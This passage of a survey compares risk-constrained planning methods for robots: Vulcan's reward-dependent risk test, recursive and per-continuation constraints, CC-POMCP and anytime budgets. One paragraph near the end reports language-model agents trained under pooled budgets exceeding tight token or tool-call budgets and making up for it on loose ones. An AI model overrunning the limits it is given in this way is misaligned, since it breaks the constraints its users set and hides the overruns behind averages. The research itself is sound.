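Standard tree search usually keeps only the total reward of each simulated run. Vulcan stores the individual states because it would otherwise have to recompute their rewards and risks, which is slow in the problems Ayton and Williams had in mind. Carpin (2024), in *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using Monte Carlo Tree Search*, objects that storing every explored history limits the method to discrete states. Ayton and Williams expect Vulcan to do badly when there are few states, many loops and a very long horizon, because it treats two routes to the same state as separate problems.

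### Experiments

Ayton and Williams first measured how much reward the test costs, using a gambling game small enough to solve exactly. The player chooses among three machines with known payouts but uncertain odds, and updates its estimate of the odds after each play. The machines break with probabilities of 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0015 per play, which ends the game. The player can also quit at any time, without risk, for 0.25 points per remaining play. Under $\Delta(x)=0.002x$, VulcanFS compared with the best deterministic policy as follows:

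| Number of plays | Best reward | Reward with the test | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | none |
| 3 | 1.53 | 1.49 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 2.06 | 2.02 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 2.61 | 2.52 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 3.15 | 3.07 | 2.6% |
| 7 | 3.70 | 3.60 | 2.8% |
| 8 | 4.25 | 4.13 | 2.8% |

From three plays on, the loss stays about the same, but it depends on the limit. With four plays and limits from $0.0005x$ to $0.003x$, it averaged 4.45% in cases with any loss and exceeded 6% in a few narrow ranges. As the limit loosens, the best policy improves in small steps, while the VulcanFS policy stays the same for longer and then jumps.

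The rover's loss of 36% was much larger. The gambling game suits the test because all three machines carry small risks, and an unlucky payout does not put the player in a dangerous position. Losses could be well above a few percent in problems where the danger in the rest of the run depends on earlier luck.

The test saves a lot of time. With six plays, VulcanFS was 600 times faster than the exact method for deterministic policies when both treated every history separately. It was more than 50 times faster than a linear program that could randomise its policy and merge identical states. With nine plays, VulcanFS took about 18 minutes. After 60 seconds, Vulcan's reward was on average within 0.08% of VulcanFS's, and Vulcan found the same policy in 90% of its 60 runs.

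Ayton and Williams also compared Vulcan with RAO\*, which finds the best deterministic policy using estimates of future reward and risk. For games of up to seven plays, RAO\* was about twice as fast. With ten plays and a fixed risk limit of 0.0125, RAO\* took 3,515.9 seconds. Vulcan always returned a complete policy once it had 310 seconds, about an eleventh of that time, and lost 1.2% of the reward on average.

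In this comparison, RAO\* used the immediate risk of the next action as its estimate of future risk. This is exactly the minimum future risk, because the player can always quit afterwards. Its estimate of reward was cruder, at 0.7 points for every remaining play, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. The comparison used a fixed limit, so it doesn't show how the two methods compare when the limit depends on reward.

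The largest experiment simulated a vehicle collecting measurements on a grid with two obstacles. The expected rewards came from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a quantity at unvisited places from earlier measurements. The vehicle made nine moves, each in one of eight directions and with four possible measurements, so there were $(8\times4)^9\approx3.5\times10^{13}$ histories. Its position became less certain with every move, which made obstacles more dangerous later in the run.

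After 180 seconds of planning, Vulcan produced a policy that sent the vehicle through the narrow gap between the obstacles if nearby measurements were high and usually turned it away if they were low. In one outcome, the vehicle went through the gap because its earlier measurements had been high, although it found little there. This can happen because the test sums reward over the whole history, so reward collected earlier can permit risk later. The experiment shows that Vulcan can handle a problem of this size, but not how much reward is lost by applying the test, because nobody knows the best possible reward for this problem.

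### When the search stops early

The theorem applies to a policy only if every history it can produce has passed the test to the end of the run. If Vulcan runs out of time first, the cleanup treats each point where exploration stopped as the end of the run. Ayton and Williams state that the guarantee then covers only the states the search has explored.

An unfinished search can therefore miss later risks, just as a short planning window can. If it stops inside the locked corridor, the history so far contains no risk and passes the cleanup, although every exit carries a risk of 0.20. In the ten-play game, policies from short searches also looked better than they were. Their average reported reward fell as the search continued, because Vulcan found more of the histories that broke the limit.

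Ayton and Williams argue that the unexplored outcomes are mostly unlikely ones, since the search samples outcomes according to their probability. The remaining danger can still be large compared with a strict limit. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the agent reaches a point where exploration stopped, and let $X$ be the expected reward up to the end of the explored part. Without further information, the best available bound is

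$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le\Delta(X)+\varepsilon .$$

If the limit is 0.0125 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the explored part, the bound is 0.0225, nearly twice the limit.

The cleanup could close the gap by testing each unfinished history together with a fallback policy that continues to the end of the run. In the gambling game, quitting is an ideal fallback because it adds reward and no risk. Every history that passes the cleanup would also pass after quitting, so even an unfinished policy could be completed within the limit. The underwater vehicle has no such fallback if its position keeps getting less certain while it waits near an obstacle.

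The theorem also gives a rule for replanning during the run. After each action, the agent may adopt any new policy whose complete histories pass the test, provided that they include the steps already taken. If the past steps have a survival probability $q_1$ and averaged rewards of $f_1$, each continuation with values $q_2$ and $f_2$ must satisfy

$$\frac1{q_1q_2}-1\le\Delta(f_1+f_2).$$

The rest of a complete old policy always meets this condition, so the planner always has a solution. It stores only $q_1$ and $f_1$, whereas the exact method in the previous section needed a reward floor and a risk ceiling for every branch. Searching again from the current state with $q_1=1$ and $f_1=0$ would ignore the risk already taken and could exceed the risk limit, as on the racetrack.

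Kurečka and colleagues argue that two earlier tree-search planners, CC-POMCP and RAMCP, update the remaining limit incorrectly after a random outcome. These planners can therefore break the limit even when the part of the tree they have explored contains a safe policy.

In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) criticize CC-POMCP and its extension to continuous problems for a different reason. Those methods guarantee that their constraint is met only once the search converges, which takes infinite time. Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner deletes dangerous actions during the search, as Vulcan does, and removes the effect of those actions from the averages stored higher in the tree. If the search stops early, every action left in the tree is safe by their definition. In simulations, the planner's choices were much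 safer than the baseline's even after very little search. But the safety guarantee, too, covers only the part of the tree that the search has expanded.

Carpin gives up an exact guarantee to handle continuous quantities such as the time remaining. In Carpin's problem, a robot must visit valuable places, for example to take soil samples in a vineyard, and reach its destination before its time or energy runs out. The planner uses sampling to estimate how likely each action is to end in failure, discards those that seem too risky, carries out the first move and plans again with the time actually left. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) uses a learned predictor of failure probability and an adaptive safety threshold. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that when a network learns such probabilities from simulations, its error on real data is unknown.

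### Measurements that the plan did not include

Vulcan's underwater vehicle could get only four different readings after each move. A real thermometer can return any value, so the vehicle's first reading would almost certainly match none of the four, and the policy would contain no action for it. The vehicle would have to replan, and a guarantee for the original policy would no longer cover the vehicle's actions.

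The 2019 method of Ayton and colleagues closes this gap. It applies an extended form of Monte Carlo tree search to its sequence of approximating problems, and its guarantee covers the policy the vehicle actually follows as it replans. The search can also stop at any time and still return an action that satisfies the constraint, whereas an unfinished Vulcan policy may not satisfy it.

The method avoids two simpler approaches. One plans explicitly for every possible measurement, which is impossible when measurements are continuous. The other constrains the plan only by the observed measurements, but the expected reward that sets the limit also depends on measurements the vehicle could have made instead.

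MIT News' *Engineers program marine robots to take calculated risks* describes a simulation in which a vehicle looked for warm water at a depth of 15 metres east of Boston Harbor. The simulation used seabed data from an earlier survey by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. At the lowest of three levels of acceptable risk, the vehicle stayed in a safe area with no high temperatures. At higher levels, it went through a narrow chasm to reach a warm region. The team also ran 10,000 simulations in randomly generated environments.

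Running 10,000 simulations can check a limit of moderate size. If the true failure probability were 0.02, they would measure it to within about 0.003. But they can't show whether a real seabed and real currents behave like the simulated ones.

In December 2018, the researchers tried the algorithm on underwater gliders off Costa Rica, where geologists were looking for oil seeps. Its routes mostly matched those the geologists on board proposed. It found a quick way up a dangerous underwater landslide, which revealed no seeps but improved the team's understanding of the terrain. The cruise shows that the method is practical at sea, but a few dives are not enough to estimate a small probability of collision.

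Few later studies have addressed limits that depend on reward. Ayton's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Query-Driven Adaptive Sampling*, again uses approximating problems to guarantee such limits, for policies with many possible actions and continuous observations. Ayton also notes that the quality of the environment model limits exploration, and adds a way to build expert knowledge into the Gaussian process. In tests on geographic data, the new models predicted more accurately than existing Gaussian process methods. Better predictions also improve safety under a reward-dependent limit.

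## Whether the limit must hold from the start or after every history

Ayton and Williams test each history separately, but the limit they want to enforce applies only to the probability of failure at the start of the run. Such a limit lets a policy offset high risk after unlucky histories with low risk after lucky ones, which is why the rover could drive on out of the sand at twice its risk limit. Other researchers want the limit to hold again after every history. Their rule stops an agent from accepting a high risk once it knows it is in trouble, but it can also leave an unlucky agent with no acceptable action.

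### A choice between two tunnels

Ho, Becker and colleagues, in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate the problem with a rover that can leave a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A earns more reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, and driving over rocks damages the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The expected total cost must not exceed 5. Before choosing, the rover gets a reading of the ground in tunnel A that is correct 80% of the time.

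If the reading is "rocky", the probability of rocks rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of tunnel A to 8. If it is "clear", the expected cost falls to 2. The two readings are equally likely, so a rover that takes tunnel A whatever the reading has an expected cost of

$$0.5\times8+0.5\times2=5 .$$

This is within the limit, so the best policy sends the rover into tunnel A even when it has good reason to expect rocks.

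In a simplified version, the rover can also start by taking a detour that has a cost of 5 and earns 10 points. Entering tunnel A regardless of the reading earns 12 points at the same expected cost, so it is the best policy under a limit that applies only at the start. In half of all runs, the rover then knowingly accepts an expected cost of 8, although it could still switch to the other tunnel at a lower cost. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour *stochastic self-destruction*. Forbidding random choices does not prevent it, since this policy is deterministic.

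An owner who sends rovers into many such caves could reasonably defend the policy, since the average damage is 5 under both policies and this one earns 12 points instead of 10. But the clear readings that other rovers get don't reduce the risk to a rover that is about to drive over rocks.

### Why replanning gives a different answer

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the rest of an optimal policy stays optimal as the agent follows it, so an agent with a correct model never has a reason to change its plan. This is *Bellman's principle*, and the tunnel example violates it. After a rocky reading, the rover has not yet incurred any cost, so a planner that replans from there still has a limit of 5. Tunnel A now has an expected cost of 8, so the new plan avoids it, although the old plan entered it. The old plan could accept a cost of 8 after a rocky reading only because the cost after a clear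 reading was 2.

A rover that replans in this way passes up the detour because the plan for tunnel A looks better, and then abandons that plan about half the time. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, it earned 6.12 points on average, while the detour would have earned 10.

Moshe Haviv described a violation of this kind in 1996. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, showed that a form of the principle still holds if the constraint changes at the states the agent can reach. For the rover, the new limits would be 8 after a rocky reading and 2 after a clear one, just as the drone had a separate promised limit for each wind condition. The rover then keeps its original plan when it replans, and the expected cost stays at 5. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) derives a "risk-to-go" that also makes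 the optimal policy consistent over time, and applies it to Haviv's example.

Inconsistent replanning is therefore not a decisive argument against a limit from the start, because a planner can avoid it by keeping to the limits it has already assigned. This does not settle whether a rover that expects rocks should be assigned a limit of 8.

### Counting past cost after every history

Ho and colleagues would not allow that promise. They require that, after every history $h_t$ the policy can produce,

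$$W(h_t)+\gamma^tV_C^\pi(b_t)\le\hat c .$$

Here $W(h_t)$ is the expected cost of the actions so far, $V_C^\pi(b_t)$ is the expected cost still to come under the present belief $b_t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\hat c$ is the limit. An equivalent rule gives the agent a budget $d$, which starts at $\hat c$ and changes after each action to

$$d(h_{t+1})=\frac{d(h_t)-C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma},$$

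where $C(b_t,a_t)$ is the expected cost of the action. Without discounting, a rover that has used 3 of its 5 has 2 left, whatever it observes next. Promised limits can differ between outcomes as long as their average fits, but this rule gives every outcome the same limit. In the tunnel example, the limit is 5 after either reading, so the rover may not enter tunnel A after a rocky one. The best remaining policy is the detour.

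The rule subtracts each action's expected cost from the budget because an agent that cannot observe its state may not know the actual cost. If an action costs either 0 or 10 with equal probability, the budget falls by 5 in both cases. A run's total cost can therefore still exceed the limit by chance, but the agent never continues with a policy that it already expects to exceed the limit.

The constraint also simplifies planning. There is always a deterministic optimal policy, because each action in a random mixture must satisfy the constraint by itself, so the agent does at least as well by always taking the best one. Bellman's principle holds again if the planner treats the belief and the remaining budget together as the state.

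However, the constraint can rule out every policy. For the rover that cannot stay put in the sand, the first move leaves 0.03 of the limit, too little for the 0.10 risk of driving out. The rover would have to abandon the mission, although it would have a feasible policy if the limit only had to hold from the start. The delivery drone could not take off either, since its risk in strong wind is at least 0.08.

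Ho and colleagues developed an algorithm called ARCS to solve the recursive problem. It first computes a policy that minimizes expected cost, to use as a fallback at the ends of its search tree. It then keeps upper and lower bounds on reward and cost for each history, and discards a history if even the lower bound on its cost exceeds the budget. When ARCS finishes, its policy satisfies every constraint and earns a reward within a preset margin of the best possible. It may never finish on some problems, but a user who stops it early still learns for how many steps the constraints are certain to hold.

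They compared ARCS with CGCP, an algorithm that finds nearly optimal policies for a limit from the start, and with a version of CGCP that replans at every step using the remaining budget. In the tiger problem, the agent must open one of two doors, with a tiger behind one of them, and can pay to listen first. In the rock problems, a rover has to find and collect valuable rocks on a grid. Each cell shows the share of runs in which the budget fell below zero, followed by the average reward:

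| Problem | CGCP, one plan | CGCP, replanned | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified tunnels | 51%, 12.00 | 0%, 6.12 | 0%, 10.00 |
| Tiger | 75%, −1.69 | 14%, −2.98 | 0%, −5.75 |
| Rocks, 4 × 4 grid | 51%, 10.43 | 78%, 1.68 | 0%, 6.52 |
| Rocks, 5 × 5 grid | 41%, 11.98 | 18%, 9.64 | 0%, 11.77 |
| Rocks, 7 × 7 grid | 36%, 10.78 | 20%, 11.17 | 0%, 6.61 |
| Three tunnels | 50%, 1.61 | 31%, 1.22 | 0%, 1.03 |

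The single CGCP plans had average costs below or very close to the limit in every problem, so they roughly met a limit that must hold only from the start. The high percentages show that they often did so by exceeding the limit in some runs and staying below it in others. In the problem with three tunnels, CGCP entered the most dangerous one about half the time even after observing rocks there. Replanning usually reduced these violations but did not eliminate them, and on the smallest grid it increased them.

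ARCS never exceeded its budget. Leaving aside the tiger problem, where all the rewards are negative, it earned 2% to 39% less than the single CGCP plan. The stricter constraint accounts for only part of this loss, because ARCS also had only 300 seconds and searches less efficiently. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit on the 5 × 5 grid until it no longer mattered, ARCS guaranteed a reward of only 14.9 in 300 seconds, compared with 23.9 for a standard solver.

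### Tree search with a price on cost

ARCS and CGCP both compute a policy before the run. For larger problems, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, plan during the run by simulating possible futures. Their planner, CC-POMCP, uses the same kind of tree search as Vulcan, but it turns the limit into a price $\lambda$ for each unit of cost, known as a *Lagrange multiplier*. The search favours actions with a high value of $Q_R-\lambda Q_C$, where $Q_R$ and $Q_C$ are the current estimates of future reward and cost. After each simulated run, the planner raises the price if the estimated cost at the root of the search tree is above the limit, and lowers it if the cost is below:

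$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha\,(Q_C-\hat c).$$

The step size $\alpha$ shrinks as the search continues. If several actions at the root are about equally good under the final Lagrange multiplier, the planner chooses among them at random, with probabilities that bring the expected cost to the limit.

Lee and colleagues also tried a simpler planner that blocks any action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit. It behaved almost randomly because the early estimates for nearly all actions were too high. On the 5 × 5 rock problem, its average cost was 12.74 under a limit of 1, while CC-POMCP's was 0.79. CC-POMCP also stayed within the limit on a rock problem with more than seven million states, at an average cost of 0.69.

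The guarantee applies only as the amount of search goes to infinity. In a version of the video game Pong, the planner had to win while keeping its paddle near the centre. Its average cost stayed just within a limit of 50, at 49.95, but exceeded a limit of 20 by about a quarter, at 25.36.

CC-POMCP enforces the limit only at the root, so it needs a new limit after every step. Lee and colleagues say this should be the current plan's expected cost given the agent's latest observation, which is 8 or 2 for the tunnel rover. The formula in their algorithm instead averages over all observations and gives 5 in both cases. The new limit can therefore rule out a plan the rover has already begun. This is consistent with Kurečka and colleagues' criticism of the planner.

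Using a single penalty weight for the whole tree also misdirects the search. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the best route starts cautiously and later takes an action that uses more of the limit. The search never concentrates on this route, because a high weight keeps it to cautious actions throughout and a low weight leads it to explore routes that exceed the limit.

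Their correction gives each history its own penalty weight on cost. A new history starts with the weight of the one before it, and the planner then adjusts that weight by comparing the estimated cost from that point with the remaining budget. It calculates this budget by subtracting past expected costs, as Ho and colleagues do. The search therefore favours policies that satisfy the recursive constraint, but it isn't guaranteed to find one.

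Stocco and colleagues tested the change on a tiger problem and on the problem from Jamgochian and colleagues in which an agent must find its position near a light without going over a cliff:

| Problem and limit | Price | Average cost | Average reward | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 0.9 | one for the whole tree | 0.66 | −4.83 | 59% |
| Tiger, 0.9 | one for each history | 0.30 | −16.17 | 27% |
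| Light and cliff, 0.1 | one for the whole tree | 0.092 | 30.31 | 10% |
| Light and cliff, 0.1 | one for each history | 0.017 | 28.00 | 2% |

A single penalty weight is enough if only the average from the start matters, since it already kept the average cost within the limit in both problems and earned more reward, especially in the tiger problem. Separate weights cut the share of runs over the limit by more than half, so they are better for someone who cares about individual runs. In a third problem, about storing carbon dioxide underground, the limit was zero, and 80% of runs exceeded it with a single weight and 90% with separate weights. Each version had only ten runs, so that difference means little.

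Neither version guarantees that the policy meets the risk limit if the search stops after a finite time. The separate Lagrange multipliers may also take longer to converge, because the planner estimates each one from the few simulations that reach its history.

### A limit on each continuation

Past cost does not have to count. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, judge every continuation as if the run were starting afresh. After each history $h$ that the policy can produce, the expected discounted cost from then on must satisfy

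$$V_c^\pi(h)\le\theta(s_t),$$

where $\theta(s_t)$ is a limit that the designer sets for the present state. One of their examples is a robot that reaches a narrow passage near people. A low average risk at deployment is then not enough, because the robot's future collision risk should be acceptable from where it now is.

Gan and Mandal require one policy to satisfy the limits at the start and after every later history. This differs from resetting the limit each time the planner replans. On the racetrack, resetting the limit kept the risk acceptable after the first curve, but the policy the car actually followed had an unacceptable risk when measured from the start.

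Such a policy may need to remember the past even when the agent can observe the state perfectly. In one example, a run begins in state $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, and both lead to $s_3$. In $s_3$, one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other has neither. The limit is 0 in $s_1$ and 1 in the other states.

A *stationary* policy, which always treats a state in the same way, must choose the worthless action in $s_3$. If it ever chose the other one, the expected cost from $s_1$ would be above 0. A policy that remembers where the run began can take the reward after $s_2$ and decline it after $s_1$. The reward comes one step later in half of the runs, so the value rises from 0 to

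$$0.5\times\gamma\times1=\frac{\gamma}{2}.$$

Accepting this loss to keep the policy simple does not make planning easy. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately best stationary policy is NP-hard, even if the policy may exceed each limit slightly. The problem is hard because a stationary policy has to make one choice in each state that suits every route leading there. Gan and Mandal use these shared choices to represent the true-or-false variables of a logical formula, so a fast planning method would also solve a logic problem known to be hard.

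Policies that remember the past are easier to find, which is surprising because there are so many more of them. The method, *value-set iteration*, computes a set of achievable pairs of reward and cost for each state, like the reward–risk pairs used for risk bounding functions:

1. Give every state a set large enough to contain all possible pairs.
2. For each state, keep only the pairs that the agent can produce by choosing its action, possibly at random, and then achieving some pair from the set of each successor.
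3. Remove the pairs whose cost is above the state's limit.
4. Repeat until the sets stop changing.

The process starts from large sets because it can stop at a wrong answer from other starting points, whereas ordinary value iteration reaches the right answer from any. If every set started out empty, for example, it would stay empty. From large sets, the process removes only pairs that no feasible policy can achieve, so the sets shrink towards the correct ones. During the run, the agent needs to remember only the pair it is currently trying to achieve, which determines how it acts and which pair it aims for next.

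To finish in finite time, the algorithm rounds the pairs to a grid. It then finds a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best and whose cost exceeds each limit by at most $\delta$. Here $\delta$ is a margin of error, not a risk limit. For a fixed discount factor, the computing time is polynomial in the size of the model, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. A designer who can't accept any excess could lower every limit by $\delta$ first.

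The method can still be slow even though it runs in polynomial time. With $\gamma=0.9$ and both margins set to 0.1, the grid has about 16 million points for each state. Gan and Mandal's software avoids checking them all by searching for the corners of each set, but their published example has only four states and five actions, so it is unclear how large a problem the method can handle. The method also discounts costs, so it does not directly enforce a limit on the probability of failure over a whole run.

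The limits depend on the state, not the expected reward, so the result does not cover risk bounding functions. The sets already contain pairs of risk and reward, so a planner could in principle remove the pairs whose risk exceeds $\Delta$ evaluated at their reward. But this would ignore past reward as well as past risk. An underwater vehicle that had already collected its samples would have no reward left to earn, so under a limit like $\Delta(x)=0.01x$ it could not take any risk on the way home. Ayton and Williams's test avoids this by counting all risk and reward since the start.

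### Limits on cost already paid

All these rules concern expected costs. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit the cost the agent has actually accumulated, which must stay within the budget at every point in every possible run. In their example, a car that runs out of fuel stops, even if its expected fuel level is above zero. Refueling counts as a negative cost.

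Their solution adds the total cost so far to the state. The agent may take an action only if every possible cost of that action keeps the total within the budget. The problem then becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with more states, and a deterministic policy is enough. A policy that ignores past costs can do very badly, because it must either be too cautious or risk going over the budget.

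The number of possible totals can be very large, and McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-hard even with one state and two actions. The knapsack problem is a special case in which each step offers one item. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard. The method is fast when the costs have few digits. When the costs have more digits but are not too large, an approximate version achieves at least the optimal reward but may exceed the budget by a small, chosen amount.

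A limit of this kind is of little use for limiting the probability of failure. If a failure counts as 1 and the budget is below 1, the agent can never take an action that has any chance of failing. Huang and colleagues' risk budget avoids this problem because it counts the predicted risk of each action against the budget, and that prediction is available before the vehicle moves.

Averaging across separate tasks can also hide budget violations. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained language-model agents to complete each request within a stated budget of tokens, tool calls or steps. They note that if training pools all the budgets, an agent can exceed the tight ones and compensate by staying well under the loose ones. Two of their training methods therefore adjust the penalty separately for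 each budget size, although requests with the same budget still share a penalty. None of their methods made the agents keep to the budget every time.

### Which limit suits which use

Four simple policies show how the rules differ. Each has an expected cost of 5, and the limit is 5 throughout, without discounting:

| Policy | Limit from the start | Past plus expected future cost | Each continuation | Cost actually paid |
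|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 5 for certain | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Take one action that costs 0 or 10 with equal probability | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Pay 3, then learn whether the rest will cost 0 or 4, with equal probability | allowed | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| Enter tunnel A whatever the reading | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

A limit that only has to hold from the start makes sense when one owner bears the losses of many similar runs and nobody else is in danger, as with a fleet of unmanned underwater vehicles. The owner cares about the share of vehicles lost, and controlling that share doesn't require the limit to hold after every history, which would reduce reward. A limit from the start may also be the only usable one when bad luck can always put the agent in a dangerous position, as with the rover that can't stay in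 place.

When other people are at risk, the limit should normally hold after every history, because pedestrians in a narrow passage are no safer for the runs in which the robot took another route. Ho and colleagues' rule suits a robot that has one allowance for a whole task. Gan and Mandal's rule is better for a service that runs indefinitely, where a good or bad month should not change what is acceptable in the next. For fuel, money or computing time, the limit should apply to what the agent has actually spent.

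Limits that depend on the state also offer a compromise. The drone's designer could set a limit of 0.05 before take-off and 0.08 in strong wind. The drone could then fly, but the designer would have decided in advance how much risk is acceptable in bad weather, instead of letting the planner balance it against the risk in calm air.

A limit from the start is also more sensitive to errors in the model, because meeting it can depend on how often favorable outcomes occur. If the rocky reading came up 60% of the time instead of 50%, with the same expected costs after each reading, the expected cost of always entering tunnel A would be $0.6\times8+0.4\times2=5.6$, which exceeds the limit of 5. A policy that keeps the expected cost within 5 after both readings would still meet the limit.

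For a particular use, it would help to know how much the stricter rules reduce reward. Ho and colleagues' experiments don't isolate this effect, because their two algorithms also differ in how well they search. A fair comparison would involve solving both problems exactly, on models small enough to allow it.

Testers would also have to break down the results by what the agent knew at the time, since the average cost is 5 both for the detour and for always entering tunnel A. This breakdown takes far more data. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk after some warning sign is below 0.05 takes about 60 runs in which the warning appears and no failure follows. If the warning appears in 1% of runs, testers need about 6,000 runs in total.

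These records should also show whether the agent had a safer option. The tunnel rover could have switched tunnels, but the rover in the sand had no other action. If agents often exceed the limit after bad luck when they could have stayed within it, that is a strong reason to apply the limit after every history. If they exceed it only when every action is too risky, the stricter rule would help only by keeping them out of such situations, and the designer would have to decide whether that is worth the missions it rules out.
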